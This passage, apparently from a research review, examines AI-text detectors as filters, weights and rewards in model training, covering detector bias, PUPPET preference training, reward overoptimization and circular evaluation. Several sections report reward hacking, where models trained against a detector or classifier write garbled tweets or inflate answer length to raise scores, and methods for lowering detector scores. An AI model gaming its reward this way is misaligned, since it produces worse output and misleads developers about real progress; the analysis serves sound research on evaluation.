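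The same study found that Open Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu pages but more on .com pages. Switching detectors would therefore change the relative influence of institutional and business pages, even among those written by humans.

A detector's false-positive rate also varies with the subject of the text. *How Short Is Too Short?* used log-likelihood to classify 50-token passages, with one threshold set for a false-positive rate of about 5%. That threshold flagged 13.2% of the human passages from Wikipedia and 0.8% of those from news.

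At 200 tokens, the log-likelihood detector caught 61.1% of the text from a Llama model and 11.5% from a Mistral model. Binoculars caught 58.5% and 59.7%, respectively. Filtering a training set with log-likelihood would keep more than twice as much of the Mistral text as of the Llama text, and a model trained on the filtered set would pick up more of Mistral's writing patterns.

### Base models look human

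Anand and colleagues showed that Pangram and GPTZero miss most text from base models. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with different openings in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*. They gave models the first sentence of a passage and had the detectors score only the continuation. When a person had written the opening, GPTZero gave the Llama-3-8B base model's text an average 96.7% probability of being human, and Pangram gave it 98.8%. For the version trained to follow instructions, the figures were 30.3% and 17.1%.

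The gaps were similar for Qwen3-8B and for machine-written openings, so the human-written opening can't be the main cause of the gaps. The two models in each comparison differ only in the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, so these detectors must be responding largely to the effects of that training.

This may be a minor problem for filtering the web, since most people who generate text presumably use assistants. It matters more for preventing model collapse in general. Drayson and colleagues produced their machine text with small models fine-tuned to continue Wikipedia articles. Such text is closer to a base model's output than to an assistant's, so a detector such as Pangram might have missed much of it.

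### When the detector changes

Several different models can share a commercial detector's name. Desai and colleagues tested Pangram 4.1, while the survey of the web used Open Pangram and checked it against Pangram 4. Error rates measured for one version may not hold for the next, and customers can't inspect the model to see what changed.

A detector update mid-project can directly alter the training data. Suppose human texts score 0.20 on average under the old version and 0.30 under the new one. With the exponent of 7.5, a typical human text scored before the update would count (0.8 / 0.7)^7.5 = 2.7 times as much as a similar text scored after it. If the developer scored the data in alphabetical order of web address, the model would learn more from sites whose addresses come early in the alphabet.

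Developers can guard against changes to the detector by scoring everything with one version and saving the raw scores with the version number and date. They can also rescore a fixed set of texts at intervals to reveal changes the company didn't announce. But unless the company keeps the old version available, nobody can score new texts on the same scale.

### Do better detectors or known labels solve the problem?

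A developer could limit detector bias by using one of the best detectors. A filter that flags almost no human text can't discriminate much between groups of human writers, and Pangram's error rates in tests are very low. This argument holds for filters used on the kinds of text that the tests covered.

We can't assume the same of other detectors. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), a small test with 49 samples, accuracy on human text ranged from 100% for two tools to 55.2% for another. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* warned that a low average false-positive rate can also hide a high rate for one group. If a detector flags none of 100 human-written texts from a group, its true false-positive rate for that group could still be as high as 3%.

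Weights are a separate matter. A detector with no false positives at all could still give formal essays 0.22 and casual ones 0.10.

**Averaging several detectors** cancels some of their errors if they make different mistakes. *LLMTrace* (2025) tested two detectors with different architectures on text from a range of generators. It ranked the generators by how difficult their text was for each detector, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.40, which suggests that each detector could compensate for some of the other's weaknesses.

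How much averaging helps depends on the correlation r between the detectors' errors. For k detectors with equally variable errors, the average has a standard deviation of

√(1/k + (1 − 1/k)·r)

times that of a single detector. Smirnov found that one shared component explained 32% of the variance in the scores of eight detectors, compared with 12.5% if they had been unrelated. If all pairs were equally correlated, this would mean an r of about 0.22. Taking that as the correlation of their errors, averaging the eight would cut the standard deviation to 56% of a single detector's, compared with 35% for independent errors. Adding more detectors of the same kind could never bring it below 47%.

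That is still a useful reduction. But Smirnov concludes that ensembles don't solve the problem, because a weighted combination of detectors flagged 19.8% of formal essays at a threshold where the best single detector flagged 7.6%. Giving the most weight to the detectors that best identify machine text could emphasise typicality, so a plain average might do better.

Averaging also cancels opposite biases, but only if they are about equally strong. In the study by Park and colleagues, editing documents from before 2023 changed MAGE's average score by −0.130 and Fast-DetectGPT's by +0.038. The mean of the two scores would still fall by 0.046, which would favour edited text. To balance the detectors, a developer would first have to measure their biases.

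Averaging detectors does not reduce the errors they all share. An average of GPTZero and Pangram would still give the Llama base model's text about a 98% chance of being human. Detectors with different names are also not necessarily independent. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used Pangram 4 only to check error rates, because its errors were too closely tied to Open Pangram's to count as a second opinion.

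When a developer already knows who wrote the texts, for example because the machine text came from the developer's own model, labels are better than detector scores for separating human from machine text. With labels, every human text gets the same weight, so formal, edited and non-native writing keep their original shares.

But most web pages have no label for whether a person or a machine wrote them. Restricting the human set to pages from before ChatGPT would make its labels fairly reliable, but it would leave out recent human writing and recent events. Texts that a person wrote and a machine polished don't fit either label. If one model produced all the candidates, they have the same label, so a developer must rank them by something else.

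Correct labels also don't remove artifacts from a steering direction. The scientific abstracts that Voznyuk and Grabovoy examined were correctly labeled, but the human texts had line breaks that most of the machine texts lacked. A difference in means computed from those labels would probably include the line breaks, just as the SV-Detect vectors included British spelling.

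## What happens to a model trained to change its detector score?

Weighting changes how often a model sees each text in a fixed pool. If the detector score is a reward instead, the model writes new texts and shifts toward whatever scored well. After enough rounds, the model may produce kinds of text that the detector was never trained or tested on.

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty on drift, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from the original model's. (It's often called a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) If the original model writes text y with probability p₀(y), and the text earns reward r(y), the ideal result of training is

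p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Say that one answer in 1,000 has an odd feature that raises the reward by 1. With β = 1, the share of such answers grows from 0.1% to 0.27%. With β = 0.1, it grows to 96%. In the weighting experiment by Drayson and colleagues, the limit of ten draws per text would have kept the same share below 0.7%.

A similar covariance rule to the one for weights applies here. As 1/β increases, the average of any property f changes at the rate Cov(r, f), calculated over the texts the model would write at that value of β. With weighting, a developer can calculate the covariance once, before training, but during optimisation it changes along with the texts, so a detector bias that hardly matters for the original model's answers can become important later.

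*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found the beginnings of such a change in a model's answers before training started. In on-policy distillation, a model writes answers and a "teacher" model rates them. The study sorted the initial answers into ten groups by rating. Answers in the highest-rated groups were much longer and more repetitive, and almost none were correct. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them more common.

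### Training on pairs of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no new scores during training. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected", and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The loss for each pair is

−log σ(β · [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))])

where p is the probability under the model in training, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the chosen answer more strongly than the original model did.

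Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Output Detectability and Task Performance Can be Jointly Optimized*, used DPO to make a model's text easier to detect, so that the model's publisher can recognise it. Their method, PUPPET, has four steps:

1. Sample five responses to each query from the original model.
2. Score each response with a detector and with a measure of how well it does the task.
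3. Normalise both scores within the five responses, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and average them.
4. Mark the response with the highest average as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then train with DPO.

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the RoBERTa detector that OpenAI built in 2019 to detect GPT-2's output. The three tasks, each with 5,000 training queries, were answering questions from Reddit, summarising news and writing essays for the IELTS English exam. The task measure for answers and summaries was ROUGE-L, which rewards long sequences of words that appear in the same order in a reference text. The language model GPT-OSS-20B graded the essays from 0 to 9.

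Here is how the third step would treat five invented essays:

| Essay | Score q | Grade | Normalised q | Normalised grade | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.990 | 6.5 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| B | 0.992 | 5.5 | −0.71 | −1.41 | −1.06 |
| C | 0.994 | 7.0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.996 | 7.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| E | 0.998 | 6.0 | 1.41 | −0.71 | 0.35 |

D is chosen and B is rejected. The detector gives all five essays near-certain scores, yet a difference of 0.002 in q counts as much as half a grade because normalisation stretches even tiny differences to full size.

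With only two responses per query, the normalised scores are always 1 and −1. If the detector and the grader rank them in opposite order, both responses average 0 and the pair provides no useful training signal. This may partly explain why PUPPET's AUROC on essays was lower with two responses than with five (94.0 versus 99.3, out of 100). Eight or eleven responses gave almost no further improvement.

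### More detectable and better at the task

Training improved both measures on all three tasks:

| Task | AUROC before | AUROC after | Task score before | Task score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 97.1 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 25.8 |
| Summaries | 92.8 | 99.8 | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| Essays | 87.0 | 99.3 | 6.77 | 7.19 |

On essays, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 10.5% to 84.5%. At 0.1%, it rose from 5.0% to 75.5%, but the test had only 200 human essays, one per prompt, so a 0.1% rate means the detector flagged none of them. Its actual false-positive rate at that threshold could be as high as 1.5%.

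The task measures also served as rewards, so part of the improvement could be specific to those measures. Saito and colleagues checked the answers and summaries with BARTScore, which they had not used in training and which compares meaning as well as wording. The scores improved from −3.72 to −3.54 for answers and from −2.98 to −2.86 for summaries. They report no such check for the essays.

They also trained models on each reward alone. The detector reward raised AUROC by up to 12.9 points but lowered ROUGE-L by up to 1.5 points and the essay grade by up to 0.3. The task-measure reward raised ROUGE-L by up to 3.1 points and the essay grade by up to 0.8, but did not reliably improve detection.

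Training with both rewards kept at least 95% of the detection gain and improved the task scores. But the essay grade rose by only 0.42 over the original model, about half the gain from the task reward alone. In further runs that weighted the two rewards differently, better detection went with lower grades.

Saito and colleagues argue that this is still better than using a watermark. When they watermarked the model trained only on the task measure, its essay grade fell by about 0.8 points to 6.76, which erased the gain from training. The same watermark lowered the original model's grade by only 0.02 points, from 6.77 to 6.75. It is unclear why the two drops differ so much, so the comparison needs to be replicated.

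Results with other models were less favourable. For Qwen3-14B, AUROC on essays rose from 65.1 to 93.6 while the grade stayed about the same. When the team trained the model on summaries and tested it on essays, AUROC rose almost as much, but the grade fell significantly, from 7.86 to 7.44. A detector reward can therefore affect writing on tasks that had no second reward for quality.

The team also had another model paraphrase the outputs, and the trained Llama model's AUROC barely fell. They suggest that training may have taught the model higher-level features, such as sentence structure, that paraphrasing doesn't easily remove. But paraphrasing raised AUROC for the original model's essays from 87.0 to 92.9, so this detector apparently scores the paraphraser's style as machine-written. After paraphrasing, the trained model's lead on essays shrank from 12.3 points to 3.3.

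We also don't know whether training changed output length. Saito and colleagues report only the length limits used in training, which were 300 tokens for answers and 512 for summaries and essays. Detector scores and ROUGE-L can both depend on length, so some of the gains might come from a change in length.

### Do other detectors agree?

PUPPET also worked with five other detectors, in the sense that the team trained a new model on each one's scores. A separate test shows whether the effect carries over. The team took the models trained on the OpenAI detector's scores and had the other five detectors score their outputs. The table gives the average change in AUROC over the three tasks:

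| Detector | Trained on its own scores | Trained on the OpenAI detector's scores |
|---|---|---|
| MAGE | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| RADAR | +2.2 | +1.6 |

Training on the OpenAI detector's scores changed the average by at most 0.3 points for the other three detectors (Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and a RoBERTa classifier called FakeSpotAI). For each of the five detectors, the gain was no larger than when the team had trained on that detector's own scores. Saito and colleagues conclude that the gains are largely specific to the detector used in training, so they do not show that the text looks more machine-written in general.

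That conclusion is plausible, but the test could hardly have shown anything else. In 11 of the 15 combinations of detector and task, the original model's AUROC was already at least 99. A detector that already separates nearly all the texts can't improve much, even if its scores for the machine texts rise sharply. Average scores before and after training would be more informative.

The four combinations with more room to improve involve only MAGE and RADAR. MAGE's AUROC fell by 0.3 points on summaries and 1.7 on essays, while RADAR's rose by 1.8 on answers and 2.9 on essays. The clearest evidence comes from MAGE on essays, because it started at 89.4, close to the OpenAI detector's 87.0, and so had almost as much room to improve. Training raised the OpenAI detector's AUROC to 99.3 but lowered MAGE's to 87.7.

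A detector-specific change may be all that a publisher needs. Before training, the OpenAI detector's scores separated Llama's essays from Qwen3-8B's with an AUROC of 77.7. Training Llama with PUPPET raised this to 99.1. The score does carry information about provenance in this case, because the publisher trained the model to change it. Training Qwen instead worked less well. The AUROC for separating its summaries from the original Llama's was only 59.7, because Llama's scores were already high.

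### Lower scores without human writing

Training can also lower detector scores, and the resulting text needn't resemble human writing. Pedrotti, Papucci and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, shifted two models toward the style of human texts to create harder tests for detectors. They trained the models on examples of human and machine text, not on detector scores. Most detectors were less accurate on the new outputs.

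The team also measured the gap between human and machine news articles across many linguistic features, using Pillai's trace, a statistic that is higher when two groups are further apart. For Llama, it was 0.7628 before training and 0.7635 after, so the overall gap did not close. Some features, including word length and the share of content words, moved further from human writing. In a variant that chose training examples for particular features, the statistic fell only to 0.7137.

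People's judgements didn't follow the detectors' either. Raters saw pairs of articles and picked the one they thought was written by AI. For the variant with selected examples, their accuracy by majority vote rose from 52% to 70% for Llama and fell from 79% to 65% for Gemma. These figures are rough, because there were 100 pairs per model and agreement between raters was very low. Still, if lower detector scores meant more human writing, one would expect accuracy to fall for Llama too.

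Using the detector's verdict directly as the reward can produce much worse text. In an early reinforcement-learning study, *How well can machine-generated texts be identified* (2023), Schneider, Steuber and colleagues trained models to write tweets that a detector would classify as human. They had to add penalties for repeated words, too many special characters, bad grammar and other faults, many of which they found by reading the output of trial runs. Without these penalties, the models wrote considerably worse tweets, such as "Something for Administrator930 Macy's Displays! RIP Family Members".

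The detector learned to separate ordinary human tweets from ordinary machine-written ones. Garbled text like this belongs to neither group, so the detector may not recognise it as bad writing. The added penalties didn't guarantee good prose either. When Schneider and colleagues relaxed the grammar rule for a larger model, the detector missed more of that model's tweets, but their linguistic quality fell.

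PUPPET shows no comparable collapse, possibly because it samples and scores all its responses before training, so the detector ranks only the original model's ordinary outputs. In reinforcement learning, if an output scores well because of a flaw in the detector, the reward can push the model further toward such outputs in the next round.

### What can a second reward or a drift penalty repair?

A second reward can protect the qualities it measures. In PUPPET, adding the grader turned a loss of up to 0.3 points into a gain of 0.42. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes the same principle for music, with one reward for how well the model does its task and another for how realistic the music is. A sequence that exploits one reward tends to lose points on the other.

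The second reward can also be biased, though. As with averaged detectors, length bias cancels only if the two rewards have equally strong length biases in opposite directions.

*Writing-Zero* (2025) reports that reward models for creative writing tend to score longer responses higher. A model trained with an ordinary reward model wrote responses that averaged 1,872 units in length, including 417 units of needless explanation. With a reward model that compares responses, the figures were 1,292 and 58. Combining an ordinary reward model with a detector that favours long text would make the length problem worse.

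A drift penalty is good at preventing gibberish. If a text is a million times less likely than another under the original model, it needs a reward advantage of 13.8β to become equally likely, according to the formula for the ideal result. But the penalty does much less to prevent wordy or formal answers, because the original model already writes them fairly often.

The penalty also reduces wanted and unwanted changes alike. When it is strong, the average of any property f changes by about Cov(r, f) / β, so doubling β roughly halves both the drift toward longer text and the change the developer wanted.

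*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained models on answers to legal and financial questions, with other language models grading the answers. Without an effective penalty, average length grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, whichever model did the grading. In a separate case, a model's average response length fell from 808 tokens to about one.

Length can grow out of control even with a penalty. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a small classifier to distinguish example answers by GPT-5.1 from those of a smaller model, then rewarded the smaller model for answers that looked like the examples. This resembles a detector reward, except that the model was imitating another AI's writing. The classifier used eight features, including length. The smaller model had already learned to imitate the examples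 directly before it was trained with this reward.

During training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the examples averaged only 532. The classifier had learned that longer answers were more likely to be examples, and it applied this even to unrealistically long answers. With its weights for adult readers, and ignoring interactions with other features, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplies the classifier's odds that the answer is an example by about 11.

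By the end of training, the classifier usually rated the model's imitations as more genuine than real GPT-5.1 examples. A random example outscored a random answer from the trained model only 7.6% of the time. However, another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 58.1% of the time, excluding ties.

Wiliński and colleagues tested two remedies. Retraining the classifier on the model's latest answers kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the share of wins to 85.8%. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with wins at 83.7%. Removing a feature is simpler than retraining, but a developer has to know which feature is causing the problem and be able to remove it. This is easy with eight named features but hard with a detector like RoBERTa, which has no such list.

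Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a large neural classifier that compared a model's answers with those of GPT-5-Chat. When they kept the classifier fixed, the model began to exploit it after about 300 training steps, producing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. When they updated the classifier throughout training, the model remained stable for thousands of steps.

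Updating the classifier didn't remove all drift. One model's answers still grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while GPT-5-Chat's averaged 329. Chi and colleagues chose which version of each model to report partly by whether its responses were an acceptable length, so their main results would exclude any version that had become far too wordy.

Another approach is to penalise outputs about which the reward model is uncertain. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey about image generators, describes a method that does this because models often exploit a reward where the reward model is uncertain. With detectors, this would help only if the detector tended to be uncertain about the texts it misclassifies. GPTZero was confidently wrong about most text from a Llama base model, so the penalty would not have applied to that text.

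A developer who buys scores from a company can't update the detector throughout training. A developer with an open detector could, but the same text would then get different scores at different stages, so the developer couldn't use the scores to track progress.

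## Why can the detector that supplied the signal not judge the result?

A developer who filters a pool of text with a detector cannot use the same detector to measure how much machine text remains. Binoculars, for example, misses most machine text outside English, so a non-English pool filtered with it would still contain nearly as large a share of machine text as before. If the developer then ran Binoculars on the remaining texts, it would flag none of them, because the filter had already removed every text it flags.

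Training and steering have the same problem in a less obvious form. The argument has four steps:

1. A detector's score is the property the developer wants (the target) plus the detector's error.
2. Choosing texts by score favours a high target value, and it also favours a flattering error.
3. The same detector makes the same errors when it scores the result.
4. The score therefore improves by the sum of the two changes, and nothing in it separates them.

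The first step is true by definition, since the error is whatever is left after subtracting the target from the score. The error includes the effects of length, spelling and formality, unless the developer wants to change those. The second step would fail if a detector scored every text 0.1 too high, because all the errors would be equal and selection couldn't favour any of them. The third would fail if the errors were random each time, because a new test wouldn't repeat them. But real detectors make errors that vary between texts and recur on texts of the same kind.

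### The best of 100 texts

Let the detector's score be S = T + e, where T is the target and e is the error, with the sign chosen so that a higher score is better for the developer. Suppose that T and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A model writes 100 texts, and the developer keeps the one with the highest S.

The variance of S is then 2 and its standard deviation 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws lies 2.51 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the chosen text has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of that is real. With means of 0, it is

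E[T | S = s] = s · Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(e))

The two variances are equal here, so half of the score is target and half is error. The expected target value is 1.77, so the detector's score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

Choosing from more texts widens the gap between the score and the target value. The highest-scoring of 10 texts has an expected score of 2.18 and an expected target value of 1.09. With 10,000 texts, the expected score rises to 5.45 and the expected target value to only 2.72.

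A high AUROC doesn't prevent this, because the effect depends on how much the target and the error vary among the candidates. If the candidates are all similar in quality, most of the variation in S is error. With an error variance of 3 instead of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected score of 5.02 but an expected target value of only 1.25.

The target can even get worse when the features that raise the detector's score also damage the text. For example, when Schneider and colleagues rewarded models for writing tweets that looked human, the models wrote garbled ones. If the error has a variance of 4 and a correlation of −0.6 with the target, the chosen text has an average score of 4.04 but an average target value of −0.31, slightly worse than that of a text picked at random.

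Gao and colleagues found such a decline in an experiment. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judges and trained smaller models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers by a proxy's score and used the large model to measure the result. The large model's score followed

score = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

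Here n is the number of answers to choose from, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, even though the proxy's own score keeps rising. The team chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

Independent normal errors can't produce that fall, so real errors are worse than the ones in the 3.55 example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They also tried reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model. At a given distance from that model, the penalty raised the proxy's score without measurably raising the large model's, although they warn that this may depend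 on their settings.

The large model stands in for human judges and may share errors with the proxies, so the gap between the proxies and human judgement could be bigger than the measured gap. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still uses this design, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It estimates the judge's reward and the proxy reward separately.

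### Three degrees of reuse

A developer can evaluate the result by reusing the same texts, running the same detector on new texts, or running a different detector that shares training data or an underlying language model with the first. These choices weaken the evaluation to different degrees.

Suppose a developer tries 100 versions of a steering vector, with different layers and strengths, and keeps the one with the best average score on a small set of outputs. Each version's score now has three parts: its true effect on the target, the detector's lasting error about the texts it produces, and luck in this particular set of outputs. If the parts are independent and each has a variance of 1, the expected scores for the chosen vector are as follows:

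| How the developer tests the chosen vector | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Same detector, same texts | 4.34 |
| Same detector, new texts | 2.90 |
| Second detector, new texts, errors correlated 0.5 with the first | 2.17 |
| Perfect measure of the target | 1.45 |

Testing the chosen vector on new texts removes the effect of luck, because luck in one set of outputs doesn't carry over to another, but it doesn't remove the detector's systematic error. If the vector makes texts longer and the detector gives long texts better scores, the new texts will get better scores too.

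### Luck, and what neuroscience learned about it

Neuroscientists call it "double dipping" to use the same data both to select what to analyse and to analyse it. Brain scans record activity in about 100,000 small volumes called voxels, and researchers often select the voxels that respond to something before analysing them in detail. In 2009, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues showed in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* what can happen when both steps use the same data. They count weighting and sorting as forms of selection, so their warning covers weighting by score as well as filtering.

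In one of their examples, people looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks, such as judging whether the object was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether they could tell the kind of object and the task from activity in one brain region. They used all the recordings to select voxels, then trained a classifier on half of the recordings and tested it on the other half. It identified both the object category and the task with over 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

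They then replaced the recordings with random numbers and got equivalent results. The team had selected voxels using both halves of the data, so the classifier's training and test halves only looked separate. When they selected voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real recordings, task accuracy also fell to chance, while object-category accuracy fell to about 75% and remained significant. The circular analysis had given more than 90% accuracy for both the spurious task effect and the real category effect.

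Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this mistake. Kriegeskorte and colleagues don't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion may be small or may not affect a paper's main claim.

A test can be circular even if it uses a different measure from the one that guided the selection. In a simulation, researchers made a brain region equally active under conditions A and B and inactive under condition D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, then compared A with B in the same data. The difference between A and B was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, four times the expected rate. Similarly, a developer who picks a steering strength by q and then reports the log-perplexity of the same outputs hasn't run an independent test.

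*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes another version of this problem. Researchers group neurons by their activity before a treatment, then find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were probably quiet only by chance and would have become more active without the treatment. A developer makes the same mistake by testing a steering vector only on the prompts whose answers scored worst on the detector. If half of the variance in scores comes from the prompt and half from chance, the scores of new answers to those prompts will move halfway back to the average without any steering. The developer therefore needs to compare the steered answers with new unsteered answers to the same prompts.

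More than a decade after the 2009 paper, neuroscientists still worry about double dipping. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how it can happen over months, as researchers alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they no longer know which came first. Anyone who adjusts a model while watching a detector score can easily make the same mistake. Setting aside test texts before the first adjustment prevents it.

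It's also possible to select and test on the same data if the statistic used for selection is independent of the one used for testing. *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses* (Bowman, Brooks and colleagues, 2020) analyses one such method for choosing which stretch of a brain recording to study. Kriegeskorte and colleagues caution that two comparisons can look unrelated and still be dependent in the data. Independence seems even harder to achieve with detectors, since so many properties of a text are related to its score.

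### The same detector on new texts

Testing on new data can show that a result was luck, but not that a real effect has been explained wrongly. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, distinguishes circular analyses of noise, which produce results that don't replicate, from circular analyses of knowledge, in which a new explanation passes its test only because the test left out something already known. He estimates that the problem has affected more than 3,000 studies in network neuroscience over ten years.

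His toy example is "cosmicity", the brain's resemblance to the universe. Both have billions of interacting parts spread out in space, so brains would score high on cosmicity in every new dataset. That wouldn't show that brain activity works like the universe, because the known structure of neural circuits already accounts for the resemblance.

If a steering vector lowers q only by making answers longer, the drop will replicate on every new set of prompts, but it won't be evidence that the vector contains human style. Rubinov proposes comparing a result with random data that match everything already known to matter. Here that would mean checking whether unsteered answers of the same length score just as low.

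The closest real case is the reduction of toxic language. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) used Perspective API, a classifier that scores how likely a text is to be toxic. They removed web documents that scored above a threshold, trained language models on the rest, and evaluated the models with the same classifier. With the strictest filter, which kept 22% of the documents, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored above 0.5 fell from 44% to 17%.

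Human raters confirmed that toxicity had fallen. Average human ratings and average classifier scores mostly fell together across the methods the team tried. The circular measure therefore showed the correct direction of change, but human ratings were needed to confirm it.

The agreement broke down among the texts that still scored high. For the models with the strongest interventions, raters considered most continuations that scored above 0.75 harmless. Some of these false alarms came from words for particular groups of people. Of the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

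The equation S = T + e, where S is the score, T is the true toxicity and e is the error, explains this. As long as some texts are very toxic, much of the variation in the score is real. Once training has removed most of the toxicity, T varies little, and the highest scores go mainly to texts with a large error. Successful training can therefore make the score a poor guide. Pushing it down further might only remove harmless text, and Welbl and colleagues found signs of such damage. Their filters made the models worse at predicting all the groups of text they examined, especially texts about or by marginalised groups.

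In this case, reusing the score made the most strongly filtered models look worse than they were, at least among high-scoring texts, so reuse doesn't always exaggerate success. The same could happen with detectors if a model's outputs became convincingly human and only the formal ones still scored high.

### A different detector with related errors

Welbl and colleagues also filtered some models' outputs during generation. They used a separate classifier for this, so that Perspective API would not both select and judge the texts. This is better than using one classifier for both tasks, but the two classifiers were trained on online comments that people had rated for toxicity, so they could easily share errors.

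In the best-of-100 example, suppose a second detector's errors have the same variance as the first's and a correlation of 0.5 with them. Its expected score for the chosen text would be 1.77 + 0.5 × 1.77 = 2.66, still 50% too high. With the correlation of 0.22 estimated from Smirnov's eight detectors, the expected score would be 2.16.

Without knowing how strongly the two detectors' errors correlate, a developer can't tell from their scores how much the target improved. If the first detector gives an average score of 3.55 and the second gives 2.66, the target could have improved by 2.66 if three quarters of the first score's variance is real and the errors are independent. It could also have improved by 1.77 if half of the variance is real and the errors correlate at 0.5, or by 0.89 if a quarter is real and the errors correlate at 0.67.

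*Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) tested this with machine translation. Earlier work had assumed that one automatic metric could safely judge translations that another had selected. The team had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 translations of each passage and used a metric to choose one. The baseline was a single translation produced by always taking the model's most probable next token.

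Here is how five metrics scored the baseline and the translations that MetricX-QE, one of the metrics, had selected:

| Metric | Baseline | Selected by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| COMET22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The selected translations improve most on MetricX-QE itself, and they also improve substantially on the closely related MetricX. They score higher on XCOMET-XXL, which comes from a different family of metrics, and on five of the other metrics, including MetricX. But human raters considered these translations worse than the baseline. Selecting with any single metric generally failed to beat the baseline in the human evaluation.

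One source text was a Chinese sentence about a seller who had not yet shipped an order. Using MetricX and using XCOMET-XXL both led to a fluent translation that wrongly said the item was out of stock, and each metric gave it a better score than the baseline. Two other metrics gave it lower scores.

The raters assessed 400 passages in each of six language pairs, with only one rater per passage, so individual ratings may be unreliable. The finding also conflicts with earlier human evaluations, in which selection by a single metric improved translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that newer models leave less room for improvement. Their raters scored the baseline better than professional translators' versions. If the suggestion is right, the candidates now differ less in real quality, so selection depends more on the metric's errors, as in the example with an error variance of 3.

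A judge whose errors are unrelated to the selector's is still of little use if it barely responds to the target. In the table, chrF disagrees strongly with MetricX-QE, and it works very differently, by comparing sequences of characters with a reference translation. But it was a weak measure of quality in this study, with rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.13 with the human ratings.

Selecting by several metrics worked better. The team ranked the candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank, and raters preferred the best of these combinations to the baseline. The best-of-100 example shows why, since selecting by the average of two detectors raises the expected target value from 1.77 to 1.90 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 2.05 if their errors are independent. But both detectors have then influenced the selection, so neither can serve as an outside judge.

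Detectors can be related in the same way as metrics, for example if they were trained on the same collection or use the same Falcon models to compute probabilities. Saito and colleagues found that the gains from training were largely specific to one detector, which suggests that some errors aren't widely shared. A second detector may therefore be a useful check, but each pair has to be tested for shared errors.

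### When is the same detector the right measure?

A reused score is a good way to check whether an intervention had any effect. If q doesn't change on new texts after a developer adds a steering vector, the vector is probably too weak or at the wrong layer, and there's little point in paying people to read the outputs. In principle, the target could improve while the error gets worse by the same amount, but that is unlikely. If q falls much further than it does with shuffled-score vectors, the developer also learns that this particular direction affects this detector's score.

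The circularity argument doesn't apply when the detector's score is itself the target. A company that wants to trace its own model's text with its own detector doesn't need other detectors or readers to agree, so the error e is zero by definition. Saito and colleagues compare their method to a watermark, which a provider checks with a secret key. Their test measures how well the detector's scores separate Llama's text from Qwen's, which is what a provider would want to know.

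Such a provider still needs new texts for the test and human texts to measure false positives. The method can also do worse than an alternative on the same measure. At a 1% false-positive rate on essays, the strongest watermark in the comparison identified 99.0% of the outputs, while the trained model's detector identified 84.5%.

Unlike a secret key, the OpenAI detector is public, so another developer could train a model to raise the same score. If both models scored near 1, the score would no longer show which of them wrote a text. A provider that depends on this method would do better with a private detector.

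What a developer can claim depends on which test produced the result:

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The score improves on the texts used for tuning | The search found settings that this detector scores well on these texts | Whether the effect would appear on other texts |
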